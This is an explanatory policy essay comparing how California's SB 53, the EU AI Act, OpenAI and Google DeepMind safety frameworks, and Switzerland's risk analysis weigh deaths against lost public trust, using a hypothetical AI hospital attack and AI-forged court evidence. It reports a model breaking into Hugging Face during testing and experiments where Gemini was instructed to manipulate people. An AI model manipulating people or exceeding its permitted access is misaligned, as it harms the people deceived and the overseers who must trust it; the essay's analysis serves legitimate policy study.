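SB 53 does not add up harm across separate incidents. If forgers corrupted 1,000 unrelated cases at a cost of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but each case would reach only 0.2% of the threshold. Twenty separate attacks that killed ten people each would also fall short, although together they would kill as many people as Event A.

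SB 53's single-incident rule excludes lost trust more readily than deaths because trust usually erodes slowly. American confidence in the courts, for example, fell 24 points over four years. Even if SB 53 had a threshold for a 15-point fall in trust, that decline would qualify only if someone could attribute at least 15 points of it to one incident.

The discovery of the forgeries in Event B does not count as a single incident under the law, because the model must do something on the list during the incident, and it did none of those things when the forgeries came to light. The July 2025 wording, "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", was broader. It could have covered one gang selling forged evidence to hundreds of litigants, but probably not hundreds of litigants acting independently.

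A decent argument for the rule is that almost any widely used technology contributes to more than 50 serious injuries over enough years and users, so without some limit on which injuries can be added together, every developer would always be over the threshold. But the wording "scheme, or course of conduct" also set such a limit, and it was less strict.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models ("providers") have applied since August 2025. Its equivalent of catastrophic risk is "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

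One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content as examples. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

This definition gives no numbers for deaths, money or trust, so it doesn't imply how much of one equals a given amount of another. It also doesn't require a single incident, so a slow decline in trust could in principle qualify. However, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which matters for Event B. If a cheap phone app can fake a threatening voicemail, a provider could argue that its large model adds nothing to the danger.

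The Act has a separate definition of a "serious incident", which providers of models with systemic risk must report to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
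- serious harm to property or the environment

The first of these requires only one death, whereas California requires 51 deaths or serious injuries for most purposes. Event A would far exceed the threshold for a serious incident.

Whether Event B counts is less certain. The list does not include two million people losing trust in the courts. But a defendant imprisoned because of a forged video has lost something that fundamental rights are supposed to protect, and if the forgery led to a breach of EU rules on fair trials, the provider might have to report it. The incident would then count because of the wrong done to that defendant, even if nobody else heard about it and trust in the courts stayed at 60%.

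An assessor who looked only at trust would miss that case. The Act covers it by excluding loss of confidence, though people can reasonably think that loss is part of what makes Event B so bad.

### What a provider must do about a risk to trust

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

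The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess for its most capable models. Three resemble items on the Californian list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and cyberattacks. The fourth, which has no Californian counterpart, is harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

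A judge is presumably a high-stakes decision-maker, so a provider could reasonably treat forged evidence as part of this risk. But the Code's description seems mainly to cover models that persuade people, often over a long conversation, whereas a forged video needs only to look real. Manipulation also refers to the deception of the judge, but the public loses trust later, when it learns that the evidence was forged.

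For each of the four risks, a signatory must work out how its model could cause harm, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. If the risk exceeds that level, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. It must also give the AI Office a written report and keep watching for problems after release.

Besides these four risks, a signatory must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes. A company that looks properly and concludes that its model poses no such risk need not assess them further. A December 2024 draft also required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but later drafts moved it into this wider group, which significantly weakened the Code's coverage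 of expressive harm.

Providers don't have to measure confidence in the courts or estimate how many people would lose it. No regulator has told them how much lost trust is too much, so two companies could set very different limits and both comply. A fall in trust alone doesn't require them to file a report. The Act separately requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This might help a court spot a fake, but a forger can use a tool that doesn't comply.

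The penalties at least give companies a reason to take the assessment seriously. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Why legislators might keep the definition narrow

California's official explanation is that legislators should concentrate on what AI adds to existing dangers. An expert group that Newsom convened after his veto recommended this focus on "marginal risk". The Assembly committee's second analysis of *SB 53*, from September 2025, applies the idea, arguing that everything on the list used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might help someone read about dangerous pathogens, while a frontier model could guide them through making one.

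Forged evidence seems to pass that test too. Making a convincing fake video of a named person used to require a skilled team and now takes a few minutes. It is less clear that persuasion passes, since people have always been able to persuade each other. But the committee cited research in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, especially when they had personal information. It described bots that posed as real people on Reddit to change users' minds, and warned that such exploitation at scale could undermine democratic institutions. It also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on how persuasive AI could erode "consensus reality", but none of this led to an entry on the list.

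#### Legal certainty

Companies want to know in advance whether a law applies to them. In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations called for a "brightline threshold" for what employees could report as whistleblowers. They thought even "specific and substantial danger to public health or safety" was too subjective. They would probably have objected as well to a standard based on lost trust, such as "serious damage to confidence in the courts".

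The threshold of 50 is less exact than it looks. Anyone can count the dead after an attack, but when the company writes its plan beforehand, someone has to judge whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will "materially contribute" to 51 deaths, and each of those terms is open to argument. A threshold for trust could be just as exact on paper, because two polls of 1,000 people can measure a change in trust to within about four points, enough to detect a fall of 20.

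#### Proof of causation

A poll can show that trust fell but not why. Investigators can trace an attack on a hospital through server logs and medical records, but they have no similar way to trace a change in two million people's opinions of the courts, which also respond to delays, political trials and what newspapers choose to report. This seems to me the best reason to keep trust out of any rule that carries a penalty, since a company shouldn't have to pay for a fall in trust that would have happened anyway.

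The difficulty of proving causation is a weaker reason for leaving trust out of a plan, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to assess risks before anything has happened. Legislators could require a company to consider how its model might help forgers without making it liable for a later drop in public trust. The EU has done roughly this by requiring providers to assess manipulation while leaving lost trust off the list of reportable incidents.

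#### Free speech

American courts are suspicious of laws about persuasion, even those that only require companies to publish information, because most persuasion is protected speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as disinformation. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, so a clause requiring AI companies to report on political manipulation would have been open to the same challenge. European law gives governments more freedom to regulate persuasion.

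The First Amendment is a much better explanation for why the American laws omit harmful manipulation than for why they omit forgery. It doesn't protect perjury or fraud, so California could have listed the fabrication of court evidence without restricting political debate.

#### Political judgment

A regulator that could penalize loss of trust in government would be part of that government, so it might be tempted to treat embarrassing facts as a danger to the public. Suppose a journalist in Event B had used an AI system to compare thousands of exhibits and find the forgeries. Her work would have caused the 20-point fall in trust. Under a law that measured harm only by lost trust, her AI system would have counted as the cause of the catastrophe.

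Legislators could avoid this by counting forgeries instead of measuring lost trust. For example, they could define a catastrophe to include fabricated evidence in more than 1,000 court proceedings. Applying that definition would not require a poll or an opinion about whether the courts deserve confidence, and the journalist would not be held responsible. The developer could still fairly object that it usually can't tell whether a customer wants a fake voicemail for a film or for a trial, and that an expert who proves a recording is fake may not be able to prove which model made it. Those are good reasons to limit liability, but a company could still describe in its plan what it does to make forgery harder.

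California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the state has no scheduled review of its definition of catastrophic risk. Agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' AI laws in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

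## Persuasion and manipulation in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks

AI companies also decide for themselves which harms to prepare for. Several have published safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and commit the company to safeguards once a model reaches a set level of any of them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list in September 2025.

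### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. It graded persuasion by comparing the model with human persuaders:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are common |
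| Medium | Like an op-ed from a reputable outlet, or a chat with a typical person | Cheap help for biased journalism, campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest | Control of nation-states and interference with democracy |

OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards, and not to develop one further if it rated "critical" after them. In principle, this could have required OpenAI to hold back a model because of its possible effect on an election, even if nobody would die.

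The framework was nonetheless meant for catastrophes. In a footnote, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm to many people. In 2023 it evidently thought persuasion could count as a catastrophic risk.

### The definition of severe harm

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that its risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion.

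If "thousands" starts at 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the implied exchange rate is $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. That is five times California's rate and 1,000 times the rate at the top level of the MIT scale. A high rate makes it harder for economic damage to qualify than for deaths, and lost trust could count directly only as economic damage.

Neither invented event comes close to the threshold. Event A causes a tenth of the deaths it would need and a hundredth of the economic damage. Event B would reach $200 billion only if one adult's loss of trust in the courts for a year were valued at about $20,000. A value of $95 would be enough to reach California's threshold.

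But OpenAI uses the definition to choose which capabilities to track, and a capability qualifies if its worst plausible use would cause severe harm. A cyberattack could kill thousands, so OpenAI tracks cyberattack skills. Its safeguards against the worst attacks should also make Event A less likely, even though Event A falls short of severe harm. The event involving forged evidence also falls short, but OpenAI tracks no capability whose safeguards would make it less likely.

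### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It didn't explain which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet.

To be plausible, a risk needs an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm. Someone could use chatbots to persuade millions of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, or to stir up ethnic violence. Either could kill thousands, so persuasion seems to meet this requirement.

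The same examples meet the severity criterion. A manipulated election meets it only if it leads to deaths or an enormous economic loss, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't include damage to democracy. Lost trust, too, can count only if it leads to such harm.

Under OpenAI's criterion, a risk is net new if the same actor could not have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost. Propaganda is not new, but persuading large numbers of people through individual conversations used to be expensive. Talking to each of 10 million adults for 14 minutes would take 2.3 million hours, or about 1,300 people working full time for a year. A government could pay for that but a small extremist group could not, so persuasion arguably meets this criterion too.

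The fifth criterion is harder to meet because the harm must either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. People can correct a false belief, and the effects of a persuasive conversation fade, but an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

Persuasion is measurable in the sense that researchers can test how far a model changes people's minds. But OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, which is a much stronger requirement.

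So persuasion doesn't clearly fail, at least when the feared outcome is mass death. OpenAI also accepts a fairly indirect route to harm in another category. It tracks the ability of AI systems to speed up AI research, which kills nobody in itself, because new dangers might then arrive faster than people could manage them. One could argue similarly that a public unable to agree on facts would handle every other danger worse. OpenAI could reply that runaway AI research would be harder to reverse.

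Version 2 also has a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Persuasion isn't on this list either. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

### Criticism, and OpenAI's other policies

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He argued that a model at OpenAI's old "critical" level could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, including the people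 society would rely on to respond.

OpenAI says it deals with persuasion outside its safety framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, along with its limits on using its tools for political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI also helps run C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where a piece of media came from.

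Most of these measures take effect after a model's release. None commits OpenAI to test beforehand how persuasive the model is, or to withhold it if the results are alarming. OpenAI can also change these measures at will. In October 2026 it reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

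For Event B, though, OpenAI's work on C2PA may matter more than a persuasion test would have, because a court could use a reliable record of where each recording came from.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026 for two reasons, both concerning hacking. One of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and another had come close to the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new version of the framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9.

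### Google's level for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) keeps it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must occur as people interact with the model and must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

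Google's threshold requires a systematic change in both belief and behaviour, so a chatbot that talked one user into a bad investment wouldn't qualify. Google measures expected harm against a world without generative AI, so it doesn't count manipulation that would have happened anyway. The change must also come from interacting with the model. This probably excludes Event B, because a judge who watches a forged video isn't interacting with the model that made it.

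Google's definition doesn't mention lost trust. If a chatbot persuaded two million people that their courts were corrupt, Google's assessors would still have to ask what harm came of that change in belief. The wording therefore suggests that lost trust is a route to severe harm. But Google never defines "severe" in deaths, dollars or anything else, so an assessor could decide that a collapse of confidence in the courts was severe in itself, which OpenAI's definition rules out. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Google gives lost trust its own weight in this way.

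Google calls its manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. Version 3.1 of the framework added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers weapons of mass destruction and models that might escape human control, but not manipulation. A model that could do moderate damage to public debate would therefore trigger nothing under the framework, although other Google policies might apply.

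If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google must prepare a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before a general release. Google also recommends some protection against theft of the model, but argues against very costly measures because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself. In Event B the harm also built up over years, but nobody defended against it because nobody had noticed it.

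### What the European rules brought back

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European rules. It covers the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI almost certainly included manipulation because of the European rules, since California's law has no such category. The framework's description of the risk includes election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes", with no minimum number of deaths or dollars lost.

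OpenAI's document covers manipulation again, but says little about it. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and says it estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be. It gives no tiers or estimates for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This looks like less than the Code asks for, although the document is only the public summary of what OpenAI does.

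OpenAI now has two very different thresholds for a catastrophe, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in a newer document that uses figures based on California's law. Event A easily exceeds the newer threshold but falls far short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. Neither document gives a way to tell how large a fall in trust would be too large.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

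OpenAI and Google both describe the study of manipulation as immature, but there are now some large experiments. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read one-sided information cards, while others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to move them in one direction. In about half of the AI conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

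On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% otherwise. But the version told to manipulate was not significantly more effective on policy questions, so counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to predict how many minds a model will change.

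Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms. "Outcome harm" occurs if someone ends up with a belief or a choice that is bad for them. "Process harm" occurs whenever the model tries to bypass a person's reasoning, even if it fails. Process harm is close to expressive harm, since the wrong lies in how the model treats the person. Someone who takes process harm seriously would count the 30.3% as bad news even if no participant had changed a belief or choice. It would not count under Google's framework, because the manipulation level requires severe harm to result.

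Researchers at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four studies, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

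These results would have been hard to classify under OpenAI's 2023 framework. A model that beats champion debaters is well past "medium", which meant as persuasive as a typical person. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the model qualified as a "country-wide change agent", and it could not have determined that from a 14-minute chat about one policy.

The AI's advantage came mostly from the volume of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This is a good argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring, because a developer can hardly remove a model's ability to supply facts and arguments quickly. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is a reason to worry about models that get facts wrong.

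When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to produce anything like Event B's five-year fall in trust, though repeated conversations might.

These results may not fully apply to real life, partly because participants in both projects had agreed to have the conversations. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of its study, warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most comparisons.

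### Changed beliefs, lower trust and damaged institutions

None of these results shows that AI lowers trust in institutions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies and gifts to charity, but a person can change their mind about a tax without losing trust in parliament. Akbulut and colleagues asked about trust in AI, not in institutions.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined AI-made content from elections around the world and found that half of it wasn't meant to deceive. People could have made most of the deceptive half cheaply without AI. These findings weaken the claim that election deepfakes are a net new risk, but they don't show how voters reacted to the deepfakes.

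For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video was more likely to leave viewers unsure than to fool them. Viewers who were unsure had less trust in news on social media, so trust can fall even when a fake doesn't convince people.

Politicians can also dismiss real evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how well this works. They ran five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented denials in which the politician called the story fake. The denials won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

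The result for video is mildly reassuring for the courts, but it may not last as fake video gets better and more familiar. The participants were also judging politicians, whereas jurors who have just heard that their courts relied on forgeries for years might be much more willing to doubt a genuine recording.

A court can lose the public's confidence and still decide cases well, so even a proven fall in trust wouldn't establish that an institution had been damaged. That would take evidence that the institution can no longer do some of its work, for example because victims have stopped going to the police or because judges throw out authentic recordings when checking them costs too much.

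### Is the harm too uncertain to rank?

These gaps support the argument that nobody can trace how a persuasive model would weaken an institution, so nobody can rank that harm, and that companies should therefore concentrate on harms they can assess.

The argument has some force for a rule that can block a release. A company needs to know in advance which test result would block the release, and no one has identified a score on a persuasion test above which courts or elections start to fail. Scientists understand the effects of a biological weapon much better. They know roughly how a deadly pathogen spreads and kills, even if they are unsure how much a given model would help someone make one.

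But the first step is easier to study for persuasion than for weapons. Hackenburg and colleagues could run thousands of conversations and count how many people changed their minds, while no one can ethically test whether volunteers could start an epidemic. OpenAI also keeps nuclear weapons in its framework even though it can't study that risk properly. It could have put persuasion in the same research category, which would have committed it to developing better tests without blocking any release.

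An assessor who is uncertain about a harm's size can usually still make some comparisons. Suppose an assessor will say only that a year of one adult's lost trust in the courts is worth between $10 and $2,000. Event B then costs between $150 million and about $20 billion. Event A, at $4.84 billion, lies inside that range, so the assessor can't rank the two. But an accident that killed ten people and damaged nothing would cost $142 million at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, so Event B is worse than the accident even at the bottom of its range. An assessor who left out trust as too uncertain would enter Event B at $50 million and rank it below the accident.

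Researchers could narrow the range fairly cheaply. They could show one group a realistic report that courts had relied on AI forgeries and another group a report on an ordinary court scandal, then ask both whether they would still report a burglary or testify as a witness. They could ask again a year later to see whether the effect fades as quickly as the effect of an argument about policy.

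## Switzerland's price for lost public confidence

In its national risk analysis, the Swiss government counts a few days of damaged confidence in the state as CHF 27 million, a lasting loss of confidence as CHF 87 billion, and each death as CHF 7.4 million. Officials can therefore add up deaths, damage and lost confidence and compare the totals. If Events A and B are totaled this way, which one ranks as worse depends on a single judgment about Event B.

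### How the sum works

The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes how the office analyzes 44 hazards, from hailstorms to armed conflict, and updates the analysis about every five years. For each hazard, the office writes a scenario that is plausible but serious enough to matter nationally. Between 6 and 25 experts then meet to estimate the damage.

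They score 12 kinds of damage, which the office calls indicators. Three concern people: deaths, injuries and illness, and people who need assistance. One covers ecosystems, and two cover the economy (lost assets and lost output). The other six are supply interruptions, public disorder, violations of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation abroad, and loss of public confidence in government.

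Eight of the indicators have a price per unit. A life-threatening injury costs CHF 500,000, for example, and a day of disrupted public order costs CHF 500 for each person affected. The other four, including confidence, have no unit, so experts choose a class from a list of descriptions, each with a fixed price. The office then adds up all 12 amounts, so every kind of harm affects the total, which isn't the case under the MIT survey's maximum rule.

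The confidence indicator, S6, covers the state as a whole and its separate institutions, including the courts. It has eight classes:

| Class | Loss of confidence | Price (CHF) | Deaths with the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days, over an issue of medium significance | 27 million | 4 |
| 2 | One to a few weeks, over an issue of medium significance | 87 million | 12 |
| 3 | One to a few weeks, over a significant issue | 270 million | 36 |
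| 4 | Up to several weeks, with large demonstrations | 870 million | 118 |
| 5 | Several weeks, with isolated mass demonstrations or even strikes | 2.7 billion | 365 |
| 6 | Several weeks of considerable damage to general confidence, with nationwide mass demonstrations and long strikes | 8.7 billion | 1,200 |
| 7 | Several months of significant damage to general confidence, with general strikes | 27 billion | 3,600 |
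| 8 | Lasting or irreversible loss of general confidence, up to the formation of vigilante groups | 87 billion | 11,800 |

(The demonstrations and strikes are examples, not strict requirements.)

For confidence, the experts use the Delphi method, as the MIT researchers did. If the group can't agree, the office uses an average.

### Where the prices come from

The price of a death is the value of a statistical life, which the consultancy Ecoplan put at CHF 6.2 million in 2016. The federal government has since updated it to CHF 7.4 million, about half the American figure.

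The office priced lost confidence using its eight existing classes for lost assets, which are measured in francs. It gave each class of lost confidence the average value of the asset class with the same number. Asset class 6, for example, runs from CHF 5 billion to CHF 15 billion, so the office values a class 6 loss of confidence at the geometric mean, about CHF 8.7 billion (the square root of 5 times 15). The prices aren't based on any research into what people would pay.

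Class 8 for assets starts at CHF 50 billion and has no upper limit, so it has no true average. The formula gives CHF 87 billion if the class is assumed to end at CHF 150 billion.

In effect, someone set the price of confidence by deciding which description went in which row. The office cites no evidence that long strikes and nationwide demonstrations are about as bad as losing CHF 8.7 billion of property. Moving from class 5, with protests in isolated places, to class 6, with protests across the whole country, adds CHF 6 billion, the same amount as about 810 deaths.

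The office priced territory and cultural heritage in the same way, so it assigned CHF 87 billion each to a lasting loss of public confidence, a foreign occupation of a significant part of Switzerland, and serious damage to very many cultural assets. The first two may be equally bad, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three were.

The published scale shows the price under each description, so an expert who finds CHF 8.7 billion absurd for a given scandal can choose a different class. A defender of the method could say that this is how experts supply the missing judgment, but the expert would then be pricing the scandal directly and relying little on the descriptions.

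Changing one price alters its value relative to the others. In the 2025 edition the office raised the price of a death from CHF 6.2 million to CHF 7.4 million, but confidence was not among the four indicators it revised. Class 8 therefore fell from the equivalent of about 14,000 deaths to 11,800. This is a 16% drop in the price of lost confidence relative to that of a death, although nobody seems to have decided that confidence mattered less.

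The current edition even has two exchange rates between deaths and lost confidence. Only CHF 5 million of the price of a death counts towards its damage class, which keeps the class boundaries the same from one edition to the next. The office adds the other CHF 2.4 million, for lost labour and consumer spending, directly to the total. The top class for deaths averages 17,000, so a class 8 loss of confidence ranks alongside 17,000 deaths in the office's charts of damage by class but equals only 11,800 deaths in the total.

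### The hospital attack against the forged evidence

Event A's 200 deaths cost CHF 1.48 billion. If we treat one dollar as one franc, the destroyed property adds CHF 2 billion, for a total of about CHF 3.5 billion.

Event B's total is its CHF 50 million in direct costs plus the price of lost confidence:

| Class of lost confidence | Event B's total (CHF) | Worse event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 billion | A |
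| 5 | 2.75 billion | A |
| 6 | 8.75 billion | B |
| 7 | 27 billion | B |
| 8 | 87 billion | B |

The order changes between classes 5 and 6. After the individual workshops, the office holds further meetings to compare scenarios across hazards, where participants may raise or lower a rating by at most one unit. The limit is meant to prevent large changes without good reasons, but a one-unit change would be enough to reverse the order here.

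#### Which class fits?

If the class depends on duration, Event B belongs in class 8, or at least class 7, because trust in the courts stays low for five years. Classes 5 and 6 are for losses of confidence that last several weeks.

If the class depends on how many institutions lose public confidence, Event B belongs much lower. The descriptions from class 6 upwards refer to "general" confidence, and Event B is about the courts. People may trust their parliament, police and hospitals as much as before. Class 5 is the highest class that doesn't require a general loss of confidence.

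The protests meant to help experts recognize each class don't show where Event B belongs, because Event B as defined includes no demonstrations or strikes. The recent fall in American confidence in the courts didn't lead to a general strike either. People can stop trusting an institution for years without protesting, but the scale is based on the assumption that a longer loss of confidence will also be broader and more turbulent.

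The office says the indicator covers the proportion of the population that loses confidence, but none of the eight descriptions mentions a proportion. An expert who followed them closely would have no reason to rate a loss of confidence among two million people differently from one among 200,000.

Class 6 is an obvious compromise, but it fits neither the breadth nor the duration well. An expert would choose class 5 only by giving breadth clear priority over duration, so the Swiss method probably puts Event B first, though reasonable experts at a workshop could disagree.

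Some of the office's other prices offer a rough check. The office prices supply interruptions at CHF 500 per person per day for essentials such as drinking water, and multiplies this by 0.1 for "very important" services and by 0.01 for "important" ones. In scenarios where law enforcement and criminal justice matter, it classes them as "important", so a day without them costs CHF 5 per person.

Event B's 10 million person-years of lost trust are 3.65 billion person-days. At CHF 5 a day, they would cost about CHF 18 billion, but that rate is for having no police or criminal courts, and in Event B the courts are still working. For Event B to be worse than Event A, losing trust in the courts would have to be at least 19% as bad as losing the police and criminal courts. Class 5 implies 15% and class 6 implies 48%.

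This check depends on weights that have no scientific basis, as the Federal Office for Civil Protection itself says. The office classes the postal service as "very important", which gives a day without letters ten times the weight of a day without criminal justice. Someone who would reverse that ratio could much more easily rank Event B first.

Event A's total is probably too low, because people would also lose confidence in a government that had failed to protect its hospitals. If that loss were class 5, Event A's total would rise to about CHF 6.2 billion. Event A would still rank below Event B if Event B's loss of confidence were class 6, and above it if that loss were class 5.

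### What the Swiss experts found

The office (Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz in German) published its results in *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), which puts a pandemic and a long electricity shortage well ahead of every other risk that doesn't involve malicious intent. The pandemic scenario would cause CHF 100 billion to CHF 300 billion of damage. A blackout lasting two to four days in several cantons would cause CHF 3 billion to CHF 10 billion, the same range as Event A, or Event B at class 6.

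Lost confidence is a secondary factor in these results. In its commentary, the office describes it as significant for only one of the ten most damaging scenarios, a "dirty bomb" (an explosive that scatters radioactive material), and even there economic damage matters more.

The office also expects other events to reduce public confidence. After an armed conflict or any of the terrorist attacks, people would ask why the government hadn't prevented it. A nuclear accident would lead to anger and mass demonstrations against nuclear power. A large rockfall would damage confidence considerably because of the many deaths and injuries, even though the authorities responded quickly and professionally.

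The rockfall shows that the indicator counts deserved and undeserved distrust equally. People who lose faith in competent rescuers count the same as people who lose faith in courts that relied on forgeries. That may be right if the concern is how well the country will cope with its next emergency, since an evacuation order fails when people ignore it, whether or not their distrust is deserved. The indicator is less convincing as a measure of how badly the state has behaved.

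None of the 44 scenarios starts with a scandal inside a public institution. The office selects hazards that civil protection organizations would have to deal with, and leaves financial crises, espionage and organized crime to others. Serious consequences for confidence in the state are one criterion for a "major" scenario, but a scenario has to meet several. Event B would not require fire brigades or ambulance crews, so it would probably never reach a workshop. Switzerland therefore applies its price for lost confidence only to disasters that mainly do other kinds of damage.

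AI doesn't appear in any of the scenario summaries in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026), a brochure for the public. The scenario closest to Event A is a series of cyberattacks on government and business over several months. Experts called it only "somewhat plausible", because combining so many attacks would be difficult and there was no sign of a likely perpetrator.

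An AI system acting on its own would also be awkward to classify. The office estimates how often accidents and natural hazards occur, but for malicious events it rates plausibility instead, based partly on the intentions and abilities of possible perpetrators. Event A looks like an attack but has no obvious human attacker. Its classification wouldn't affect the damage total, which the office calculates the same way for both groups.

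### The Dutch, British and American assessments

The Swiss office drew on earlier work in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, where officials treat social and psychological harm differently.

The Dutch interior ministry's 2009 method has ten criteria. Three cover social and political life: disruption of daily life, damage to the democratic system, and "social psychological impact", meaning public fear and anger. Assessors grade each criterion and combine the grades in a weighted sum. They don't convert anything into euros, but the grades and weights still imply how much of one kind of harm counts as equal to another. Event B could score on both damage to the democratic system and public anger.

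Britain's National Risk Register includes "behavioural impacts", such as public outrage, alongside deaths, economic damage and other effects. The Cabinet Office publishes a single overall impact level from 1 to 5 for each risk. Outrage at the courts could therefore raise Event B's level, but outrage differs from lost trust, as people can be furious with a court because they still expect better of it.

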